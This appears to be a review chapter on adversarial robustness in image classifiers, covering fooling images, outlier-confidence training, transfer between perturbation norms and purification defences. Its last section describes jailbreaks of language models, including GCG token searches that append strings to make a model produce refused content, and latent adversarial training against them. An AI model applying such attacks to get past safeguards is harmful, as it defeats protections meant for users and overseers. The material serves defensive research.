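
In their tests, one gradient step was often enough to make the CIFAR-10 network, which had no noise training, give noise a chosen label. The network labelled almost half of its errors "frog" and never labelled plain noise "truck". After one step towards "truck", it gave that label every time. Over the ten classes, the step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, and "airplane" was the hardest at 24.7%.

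Training on random samples, like training on real digits with added random noise, taught the network little about the few directions an attacker would choose. Goodfellow and colleagues do not report testing their adversarially trained network on noise, so the 2014 paper does not show whether FGSM training itself helps against nonsense inputs.

### Fifteen rounds of fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for nonsense images. Their program stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image.

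The program generated images in two ways. The pixel method changed pixel values directly, which produced images like television static. The pattern method used a small mathematical network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical, repeating patterns. Within 200 generations, both methods produced images that an MNIST network misclassified with a median confidence of 99.99%. On ImageNet, the pixel method reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The pattern method reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. For comparison, the ImageNet network's median confidence was 86.7% on photographs it classified correctly.

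All of the retraining experiments used the pattern method, and the retrained networks had an extra class for fooling images. On MNIST, repeated attack and retraining produced a series of 15 networks, the first trained on digits alone.

The retraining did not help. Median confidence in the new fooling images was above 97% for 12 of the 14 retrained networks, including the last (99.15%). It fell to 72.52% for the fourth network in the series and 76.13% for the seventh, but rose again to 97.55% and 99.96% for the networks immediately after them. Someone who stopped after the fourth network could easily have mistaken chance variation for progress.

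The last network had learned to recognise the older fooling images. Its error rate was 0.79% on a validation set that included them, and it classified ordinary digits about as well as the first network. Fooling images made up about a quarter of its training data, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain why it could still be fooled. The search found new failures, as in the later experiments with generated digits and Go.

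On ImageNet, by contrast, retraining helped. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class and retrained once. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The retraining worked only when the new class had about seven times as many images as a normal class. On MNIST, giving the class extra weight made no difference.

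They suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This seems plausible, since a pattern generator can imitate the few plain strokes of a digit fairly well, but its patterns usually lack the textures and lighting of a photograph.

To check what the retrained network had learned, they tested it on 70 images from PicBreeder, a website where people breed pictures with the same kind of pattern generator by choosing the ones they like. Many of these pictures show recognisable objects. The network put 45 of the 70 in the fooling class, although it had never trained on pictures like them. It had apparently learned to recognise the generator's style, which explains why new images from that generator rarely fooled it.

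The ImageNet result is therefore much narrower than the fall to 11.7% suggests. A network that recognises one generator's style may still fail on static or on images made with gradients, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing the retrained network on either. They also ran only one round of retraining on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer search would have found patterns that avoid the new class.

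### Fooling images against PGD-trained networks

None of these networks had been adversarially trained on real images. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) tested networks that had been, using the PGD-trained models that Mądry and colleagues released. They started from faint random noise and took 100 gradient steps towards each class. They argued that a robust network responds well if its confidence stays low or if the noise comes to resemble the class.

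For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, two PGD-trained networks assigned noise-like images to that class with 100% confidence, just as an undefended network did. The only encouraging sign was that the "ship" images had more blue pixels near the corners, where a photograph might show water. On MNIST, the PGD-trained networks were also 100% confident, but a few of the images looked somewhat like a 3, a 4 or a 7.

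This demonstration uses a few images, one for each class and network, and doesn't estimate how often the attack succeeds. But it shows that PGD training at 8/255 doesn't rule out the failure.

In their later paper on weight decay, Galloway and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,000 noise images and a single gradient step. They compared one of the PGD-trained networks with a small network trained with weight decay. At every step size, the gap between the top two classes was more than twice as large for the PGD-trained network as for the small one. With a step of 16/255, the small network never gave the target class a probability above 50%.

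Low confidence on noise isn't enough to make a network useful, however, because a network with low confidence on every input would also pass this test. In the first paper, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa combined strong weight decay with PGD training and got a small CIFAR-10 network whose confidence in fooling images was only 29–54%. But it classified only 56% of ordinary test images correctly, so some of its low confidence may have come from fitting the data poorly. A fairer test compares a network's confidence in nonsense with its confidence in real images.

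### When noise turns into an object

A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They started from a random image and used PGD to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a chosen class. This often produced a recognisable picture of that class. The same method turned rough sketches of animals into realistic images, even though they had trained the network only to classify.

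Adversarial training can make a network robust, meaning that its answer does not change when an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph. To raise the score of "dog" substantially, the attacker then has to add features that survive small changes, such as ears and eyes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) calls this property "perceptually aligned" gradients and uses it to improve an image generator.

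On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' images got an Inception Score of 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the score probably overstates their quality. BigGAN did much better on a measure that compares generated images with real ones (7.4 against 36.0, where lower is better).

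The two experiments differed in ways that could explain some of the disagreement. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa started from unstructured noise, while Santurkar and colleagues drew each starting image from a distribution with the same average colours and pixel correlations as real images of the class. Those starting images already contained some information about the target. Santurkar and colleagues also mostly used networks trained with an L2 budget, while Galloway, Taylor and Moussa attacked networks trained with an L-infinity budget. No experiment described here changes only one of these factors, so we can't tell which mattered most.

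Santurkar and colleagues judged what an image looked like after the attack, while the fooling-image test measures how confident the network is when the image still looks like nonsense. A network can pass the first test and fail the second if its confidence rises before the object appears.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) found this in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. They started with images that belonged to none of the CIFAR-10 classes and changed them to raise the network's confidence, using increasingly large L2 budgets. With adversarially trained networks, class features did appear in the images, but the networks were already overconfident before any strong features were visible. So the two results don't really conflict. Adversarial training can give a network useful directions for turning an image into a dog without preventing it from answering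 confidently before a dog is visible.

### Training for low confidence

If the usual objective leaves out nonsense inputs, the trainer can add them. In a method called CEDA, Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise and penalised the network for being confident about any class. They made the noise from random pixels or shuffled training images, then blurred it to give it some larger-scale structure. A second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first attacks each noise image with 40 steps of PGD to make the network as confident as possible, then trains on the result. The attack's L-infinity budget was 0.3, which is large enough to change the noise considerably but didn't make it resemble a real image.

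The table shows average confidence in the top class for three CIFAR-10 networks. The lowest possible value is 10%. For the attack on noise, Hein and colleagues used 200 steps, five times as many as in training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after an attack | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
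| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA, which trains on noise, repeated the 2014 result on a harder dataset. It fixed overconfidence on plain noise but not on attacked noise. Training on attacked noise fixed both, and the error rate on ordinary photographs fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. On MNIST, however, CEDA alone kept confidence on attacked noise at 10.2%, so training on random noise can sometimes be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues may have had less success because they used a different kind of noise.

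ACET made no difference on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of objects outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Unlike noise, these photographs have the same textures and lighting as the training images, so a network can learn that noise is meaningless without learning that a photograph of a mushroom belongs to none of its classes.

The theorem still applies to ACET networks because they are also ReLU networks. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, the CIFAR-10 ACET network still reached 99.9% confidence, but the median scaling factor needed was 45.3, up from 8.1 for the ordinary network. After clipping to valid pixel values, only 3.4% of the images got more than 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary network. On SVHN, one of the four datasets, the share was still 50.2%, even though ACET was designed for this problem.

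### Combining both kinds of training

Augustin and colleagues combined ACET with ordinary adversarial training in a method called RATIO. Its objective has one term for real images x with labels y and another for outliers z, which belong to none of the classes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_o} L(\theta,z+\delta,u)\Big]$$

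The first term is the earlier min-max objective. In the second, the target u gives every class the same probability, and λ sets how much outliers count. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is lowest, at about 2.3, when the network gives each class 10%. If it gives "frog" 99% and divides the rest equally, the loss is about 6.1. Augustin and colleagues took the training outliers for their CIFAR-10 networks from a collection of 80 million small images.

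The AUC measures how well the network's confidence separates real test images from outliers, which came from datasets not used in training. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen outlier, so guessing gives 50%. In the last column, an attacker could alter each outlier by up to 1.0 in L2 distance to raise the network's confidence.

| CIFAR-10 training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | AUC, unaltered outliers | AUC, attacked outliers |
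|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 for real images | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

The most direct evidence on whether adversarial training helps is that training with a budget of 0.5 raised the AUC on attacked outliers from 1.6% to 57.4%, so some of the robustness carried over. But that is only slightly better than guessing, and the AUC on unaltered outliers fell by about five points. Including outliers in training worked much better for both attacked and unaltered outliers.

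Training on attacked outliers also helped against attacked photographs. The ACET network never trained on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, yet it classified 52.3% of them correctly. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a network to ignore misleading features, which also helps on real images. The outliers also add training data, and Augustin and colleagues report that RATIO networks were most robust at the end of training, without the decline that robust overfitting usually causes.

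RATIO worked less well with more classes. On CIFAR-100, its best AUC on attacked outliers was 55.5%, compared with 29.9% for the better adversarially trained network. ACET was hard to train. On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues had to use a smaller network because the attack on outliers seemed to stop working partway through training with the larger one. On CIFAR-100, they couldn't get a usable ACET network. Like one-step training on real images, ACET depends on an attack that keeps finding high-loss inputs as the network changes. RATIO trained without these problems, possibly because training on attacked real images made it more stable.

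### Attacks on outlier detectors

Recent work treats this as out-of-distribution detection, in which a system scores each input and rejects those that look unlike its training data. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes two ways to attack such a detector. An attacker can alter an outlier so that the detector accepts it, or a real image so that the detector rejects it. The AUC figures for attacked outliers cover only the first kind of attack. They would probably be worse if an attacker could also lower the network's confidence in real photographs.

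Rejecting anything that looks altered is also an incomplete solution. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating attacked real images as outliers, which causes unnecessary alarms. For example, a driverless car that rejected every slightly altered stop sign would avoid a wrong label but still miss the sign. The paper's defence combines adversarial training with a search for flatter regions of the loss, and improved on ATD, the strongest earlier defence against attacks on both kinds of input.

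## Does robustness extend to perturbation types not seen in training?

Rotations, brightness changes and a few corrupted pixels can put a photograph outside the perturbation budget used in training while its object remains clearly visible, so a good network should still classify it correctly. Adversarial training on small pixel changes helps against some of these alterations, does little against others, and in a few cases makes a model perform worse than it would have without adversarial training. These differences are partly due to geometry.

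### How the budgets overlap

The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. It allows every change with an L2 length of 0.031 or less. The largest change it allows, which shifts all 3,072 values by the full amount, has an L2 length of about 1.74.

Between those two lengths, whether a change fits depends on how it is spread across the values. A change of length 0.5, the usual L2 test size, fits easily when spread evenly over all 3,072 values, because each moves by 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. Spread evenly over 100 values, the same length moves each by about 13 levels, which is too much. An even change of this length has to cover at least 255 values to fit.

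Even perfect training at 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an L2 length of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the test size. An L1 budget limits only the total change, so it allows still more concentrated attacks. With a budget of 12, an attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1.

Yan and colleagues give a formula for how much an attack can lower the margin when the network is nearly linear around an image. The limit is the attack's budget times a norm of the margin's gradient. That norm is the L1 norm for an L-infinity attack, the L2 norm for an L2 attack, and the largest entry in absolute value for an L1 attack. The table shows this limit for two linear models whose weights have absolute values adding up to 100.

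| Attack | Margin lost with 3,072 equal weights | Margin lost with 100 equal weights, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| L1, 12 | 0.4 | 12.0 |

L-infinity training penalises these two models equally, so it does not favour the one that spreads its weights. But the L1 attack reduces the margin about thirty times as much in the model with concentrated weights.

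### Simple changes that cause failures

Galloway and colleagues report that the PGD-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues did worse than an equivalent undefended network when the threat model was slightly extended. They list weaknesses to changes such as adding the same constant to every pixel, rotating the digit by 20° before the attack, and flipping five random pixels.

A constant shift makes the whole image brighter or darker, which hardly affects a person's ability to read a digit. The failure may come from a crude defence that MNIST allows, rounding pixels to black or white. A network that relies on such a cut-off could fail when a brightness shift pushes many pixels across it together. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, note that the simplicity of such defences becomes a disadvantage when defending against several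 norms at once.

Adversarial training made one model more vulnerable to an attack it had not seen in training. When Galloway and colleagues trained logistic regression on FGSM examples to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the model came to rely on a few heavily weighted pixels. Setting about 20 of the 784 pixels to white, chosen for their most positive and most negative weights, was enough to reduce its accuracy to chance or below. A model without adversarial training withstood this attack but failed against FGSM. A third model, which used weight decay and started from the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, was reasonably robust to both attacks. The few-pixel attack required some knowledge of the model, but dead pixels in a camera could have a similar effect by accident.

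On CIFAR-10, the same group found a more mixed result when they randomly swapped pixel values within each colour channel of an image, which leaves the overall distribution of values unchanged. PGD training never included this alteration, but with 26% of the values swapped, the large PGD-trained network classified 31.7% of images correctly, about twice the 15.4% that the same kind of network achieved after ordinary training.

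A much smaller network did far better, at 63.1%. Galloway and colleagues had trained it with weight decay as well as PGD examples, so PGD training alone can't explain the large network's weakness. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of weight decay from that of network size.

The small network's advantage nearly disappeared when an attacker chose the pixels. Galloway and colleagues used an attack that repeatedly finds the most influential pair of values and sets both to the maximum. When limited to changing 1% of the values, the attack succeeded 28.4% of the time against the large network and 26.9% against the small one. At a 5% limit, the success rates were 89% and 88%, though that test started from only ten images. Resistance to random damage is therefore poor evidence of resistance to an attack on the same number of pixels.

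### Transfer from one norm to another

Yan and colleagues trained copies of one small CIFAR-10 network on different attack types and tested each copy against three attacks. These results are for SGD. The last column counts an image only if the network withstands all three attacks.

| Attack type in training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
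| L2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| L1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| L-infinity and L1 | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

The network trained on L-infinity attacks resisted L2 attacks much better than the geometric guarantee would suggest. At an L2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 58.20%, about seven points below that of the network trained on L2 attacks, while ordinary training gives close to 0%. But its accuracy under L1 attacks was 8.05%. This fits the linear example, where a model can resist small changes to every value and still depend too heavily on a few of them.

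The weakness to L1 attacks also depends on the architecture. When Yan and colleagues trained a vision transformer on L-infinity attacks alone, its accuracy was 32.59% under L1 attacks, slightly higher than its 30.97% under L-infinity attacks. The cause is unclear, and the transformer's accuracy on clean images was 64.65%, much lower than the convolutional network's.

### Five types of attack on ImageNet

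Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested transfer on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. The attacks were L-infinity, L2, L1 and two types that pixel norms describe poorly. The JPEG attack makes limited changes to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent an image, and the elastic attack smoothly moves parts of the picture to nearby positions. They used six or seven sizes of each type, for 32 attacks in all.

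Researchers trained a separate network on each perturbation type and size range, then tested each network against attacks of every type. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy under L2, L1, JPEG and elastic attacks. These results favour L2 for someone who can train on only one norm and doesn't know which attack to expect.

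Robustness to elastic attacks transferred poorly to other attack types. Networks trained on elastic attacks were more accurate against those attacks than against any other type. Training on larger elastic attacks generally improved resistance to large elastic attacks but reduced resistance to all others.

Kang and colleagues warn that the choice of perturbation sizes can distort comparisons between attack types. When they deliberately tested a narrower range of sizes, L1 and elastic attacks appeared stronger than over the full range. Testing only one size per type would also have hidden the harm from training on large elastic attacks. They therefore drew conclusions only from patterns that held across many sizes.

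### Why some kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that L-infinity and L1 robustness can unavoidably conflict. Their example has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, with one strong feature that usually equals the label and d weak features. Each weak feature has a mean of only η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. For an input from class +1, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum is correct about 98% of the time. Suppose the strong feature is correct 95% of the time. Either clue is good enough for ordinary classification, but each fails under a different attack:

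- An L-infinity attack of size 0.04 lowers every weak feature by 0.04. Their average sum drops from 200 to −200, while the strong feature barely changes.
- An L1 attack of size 2 flips the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spent on the weak features instead, the same budget lowers their sum by only 2.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the L-infinity attack and fails under the L1 attack, and one that relies on the weak features does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that when the L-infinity budget is 2η and the L1 budget is 2, every classifier, including one that combines both kinds of feature, has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is the error rate of always answering +1.

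They found a similar conflict between L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, moving the image can carry the strong feature to another position. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give it 49 possible positions. A classifier can ignore all 49 and use the remaining weak features, but L-infinity changes can then fool it. The lower bound on average error is slightly below 50% and approaches 50% as the number of positions grows.

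These proofs concern artificial data much simpler than photographs, so they don't show that every pair of attack types must conflict. In Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, one network reached 40.84% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 52.15% under L1 attacks, so the conflict there is only partial.

An attacker can also combine perturbation types, for example half of an L-infinity budget and half of a rotation budget on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, against a linear classifier, mixing two pixel norms this way is no stronger than using the better one alone. Mixing L-infinity changes with rotations, however, can be stronger than using either alone. They saw the same difference between the two kinds of mixture in neural networks. A network that resists each type separately may therefore still fail when an attacker combines them.

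### Training on several types at once

The obvious response is to include every expected type in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing so. With n attacks, where Aᵢ(x) is image x after attack i, the losses are

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,A_i(x),y), \qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_{i}\,L(\theta,A_i(x),y)$$

If three attacks on an image give losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.6, the average method trains on all three perturbed versions, with a mean loss of 1.3, while the worst-case method trains only on the third. Averaging is suitable when the goal is good typical performance across the perturbation types. The worst-case method is better if an attacker is expected to choose the most damaging type for each image. Both methods must run every attack first, so training on three types requires roughly three times as many attack steps as training on one.

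Each attack also has to be strong, but ordinary PGD is inefficient for L1 changes. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed an L1 attack that changes only the input values with the largest gradients at each step, then brings the total change back within the allowed limit.

Networks trained on several perturbation types usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error under each attack than networks trained on that attack alone. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from new random points, so the true accuracies could be somewhat lower than reported.

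The worst case was MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on gradient-based L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks. The network seemed to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%. L-infinity training had masked the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks relied on, so those attacks produced weak examples during training. Gradient masking can therefore occur in multi-step training as well as one-step training.

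### Resistance to a type left out of training

Running every attack on every image takes a lot of compute. Yan and colleagues instead picked one attack type for each batch, which takes about as much compute as training on a single type. In their table, the network trained only on L-infinity and L1 attacks reached 64.86% under L2 attacks, almost as high as the 65.53% of the network trained on L2 attacks.

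The linear model offers a good explanation. If w is the list of weights, an L2 attack of 0.5 lowers the margin by 0.5‖w‖₂. Because ‖w‖₂² is never more than ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute weight ‖w‖∞,

$$0.5\,\|w\|_2 \;\le\; 0.5\sqrt{\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty}\;\approx\; 0.81\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{255}\|w\|_1\cdot 12\,\|w\|_\infty}$$

The two factors under the last square root are the amounts by which the L-infinity and L1 attacks reduce the margin. The square root of their product cannot exceed the larger of the two, so the L2 attack reduces the margin by at most 81% as much as the stronger training attack does. A linear model that withstands both training attacks therefore also withstands the L2 attack. This argument ignores the limits on pixel values, and deep networks are only approximately linear, and only over short distances. Still, the result suggests training on two very different perturbation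 types, one spread over many pixels and one concentrated in a few, so that other types fall between them.

### Averaging specialised networks

Recent methods have reduced the computation needed to train on several norms. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on each task and keeps a running average of the copies' weights. From epoch 75 of 120, the copies restart from the average every five epochs. The final network is the average, so it is no larger than an ordinary one.

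The table shows some CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18. The attacks use AutoAttack, and the last column gives accuracy on images with severe natural corruptions. In multi steepest descent, a single attack computes a step for each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most.

| Training method | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 128/255 | Natural corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% | 75.20% |
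| Average loss, L-infinity and L2 | 85.61% | 39.48% | 61.34% | 74.04% |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.91% | 46.08% | 58.97% | 45.79% |
| Averaged copies, L-infinity and L2 | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% | 76.41% |
| Averaged copies, clean, L-infinity and L2 | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% | 77.76% |

Averaging the losses raised L2 robustness by about four points and lowered L-infinity robustness by about five. Averaging the weights of two specialised copies raised robustness under both norms. With a larger network, loss averaging gained nine points under L2 attacks and lost only half a point under L-infinity attacks, so the trade-off between the norms may come partly from limited capacity. On ImageNet, weight averaging improved a ResNet-50 by less than two points on either norm.

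Reporting accuracy to two decimal places makes the comparisons between methods look more certain than they are. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a method that chooses norms at random did worse than plain L-infinity training on every measure, with only 72.68% accuracy on clean images. Yan and colleagues got a much better result with a method derived from the same earlier work. Details such as the learning rate and the starting weights probably matter as much as the choice of method.

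### Natural corruptions and the 2025 benchmark

Natural corruptions such as blur, noise and fog don't come from an attacker, but they also differ from small pixel attacks. Multi steepest descent reached only 45.79% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, almost 30 points below L-infinity training, even though it improved robustness to both norms. So robustness to more kinds of attack doesn't necessarily bring robustness to natural corruptions. Including a copy trained on clean images gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, 77.76%. Wang and colleagues didn't include an ordinarily trained network in this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether L-infinity training itself helped with corruptions.

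*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests transfer on a much larger scale. It fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, which include satellite images and photographs of flowers, cars and aircraft. All adversarial training uses ten-step L-infinity attacks at 4/255. It then tests the networks on 23 perturbation types: four attacks in each of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, and 11 natural corruptions, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression.

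The best combination of network and training method scored 19.79 out of 30, an average accuracy of 66% across clean images, the three norms and corruptions. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best networks exceeded 80% in every category. These scores are high for networks trained on one attack type, and they show that robustness can transfer well when a network starts from good pretrained features.

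Networks that did well in one category also tended to do well in others. The average rank correlation was about 0.8, with 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. Some of this agreement probably reflects general quality, since a network that recognises few aircraft in clean images can't recognise many in blurred ones. Convolutional networks did best on all six datasets, and TRADES generally worked better than standard adversarial training.

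### Changing the distance, rejecting inputs and cleaning images

Pixel distances can be a poor guide to what people notice. Galloway and colleagues point out that L2 distance changes when an image shifts sideways. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel inverts every pixel, the largest possible change in every norm, yet the picture looks the same. A perceptual distance is meant to avoid this problem by comparing the internal signals that two images produce in a trained network. Adversarial training can then search for harmful images within a limit on perceptual distance, which may allow small shifts, colour changes and pixel noise together. However, the network used to measure this distance may be insensitive to some changes that people see, which would make the measure less reliable.

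A system could also reject inputs when its confidence is low, though it then gives no answer for them. This works against a new type of alteration only if the alteration lowers confidence, and ordinary adversarial training doesn't ensure that. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014, for example, remained confident in its mistakes even under the attack it had trained on. Training can instead make the network less confident as an image moves away from the original, so that its confidence is also low on changes beyond the training budget.

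Purification cleans the image before classification, so it doesn't depend as directly on the type of attack used in training. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Adversarial changes increase the reconstruction error, so the defence adjusts the image in small steps to reduce that error, then passes it to a classifier.

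On CIFAR-10, the best version of the defence reached 93.11% on clean images, 62.13% under L-infinity attacks at 8/255 and 73.57% under L2 attacks at 1.0, twice the usual L2 budget. Fine-tuning the generative model with a classification loss had raised the two robust accuracies from 50.57% and 64.53%. These tests used 200 PGD steps and averaged gradients over 20 runs because the defence is randomised. AutoAttack was a weaker test, giving 75.83% at the same L-infinity budget. Cleaning and classifying a batch of 32 images took about 30 seconds, too slow for many uses.

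### Do more epochs or attack steps help with other types?

More epochs of training on one perturbation type have sometimes improved robustness to another. In the guide, the best average accuracy was about 41% after five epochs and 66% after 50, a relative increase of 61%. Both averages include clean images and L-infinity attacks, so the gain on unseen types alone could be larger or smaller. With only five epochs, networks that had already had some adversarial training did best, perhaps because they had less left to learn.

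Yan and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they report accuracy under several attack norms for an early checkpoint and the final checkpoint of the same run. When they trained a larger convolutional network on L1 attacks with SGD, accuracy under L2 attacks rose from 36.99% at the early checkpoint to 58.03% at the final one, while accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell from 19.39% to 16.80%. They had chosen the early checkpoint for its L-infinity robustness, and its clean accuracy was only 47.59%. Much of the L2 gain therefore came from the network learning the classification task itself.

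Longer L-infinity training had mixed effects on the small network. With the Muon optimiser, L2 accuracy rose from 58.58% to 60.84% by the last epoch, but L1 accuracy fell from 10.16% to 6.00%. With SGD, both fell. Robustness to unseen perturbation types can therefore peak at a different epoch from robustness to the training attack.

There is less evidence about the number of attack steps, because none of these experiments varied it alone. Kang and colleagues used 30 steps for elastic training and 10 for the other types, and the elastic networks still transferred worst. They chose 30 because elastic attacks are harder to optimise, but weren't confident that even 30 were enough.

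The linear model suggests why extra attack steps may not help. FGSM is already exact for a linear model, so training with more steps would leave the same weakness to changes in a few pixels. Longer training did not help either. Galloway and colleagues found that, given enough updates, FGSM training at 0.25 always ended with the same few heavily weighted pixels, regardless of the initial weights.

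Training on two perturbation types doesn't remove the need to monitor robustness to both. In one run by Yan and colleagues that trained on L-infinity and L1 attacks, L-infinity accuracy fell from 39.99% at the best checkpoint to 37.87% at the last, while L1 accuracy fell from 47.68% to 11.10%. Accuracy on L2 attacks, which were not used in training, rose slightly from 61.22% to 61.69%, so testing only L-infinity and L2 would not have revealed the large drop in L1 accuracy.

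## Do language models show the same limits?

Image attacks can work in small steps because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) gives this as the reason gradient-based attacks do not apply directly to text.

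A small change to text is also hard to define. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, even though rewriting every word can preserve it. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, note that this makes it hard to alter text automatically and still know the correct label. They add that real attackers make much larger edits than most automatic methods do, and learn from each other's successes.

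Research on chatbots often doesn't require an attack to be a small change to the original input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and it succeeds no matter how little it resembles the original request. In adversarial training, the model then trains on a refusal instead of a correct label.

People and other language models write such prompts, and search programs assemble them token by token. The most common search in these experiments, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), usually appends a string of tokens to a request. At each attack step, it uses gradients to suggest replacements for single tokens, tests many of them and keeps the best. A GCG step takes far more computation than a PGD step. *MixAT* (2025) reports that one training method built on GCG takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion weights, and *Information Theoretic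 Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) says adversarial training with such searches is often impractical.

### Perturbing the model's internal signals

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Unlike tokens, the numbers can change slightly, so PGD works on them. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the lists at the input, and latent adversarial training perturbs the signals deeper in the network. A common objective is

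$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Here f turns the prompt x into internal signals, g turns those signals into a reply, y is a refusal and ỹ is a harmful reply. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes the refusal unlikely and the harmful reply likely. Training then changes the weights to make the refusal likely and the harmful reply unlikely. This is the same min-max objective as in adversarial training on images, except that δ is applied to the network's internal signals instead of its input.

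The recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps and an L2 budget of 6.0 at four places in the network, then four gradient steps on the weights. Attack steps, budgets and training steps therefore have close counterparts in text models.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models with perturbations both at the input and in deeper layers. On Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time before extra training. Ordinary refusal training lowered this to 3.9%, and adding the perturbations lowered it to 0.9%. Against an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, ordinary refusal training raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while refusal training with the perturbations lowered it to 3.3%. The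 model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

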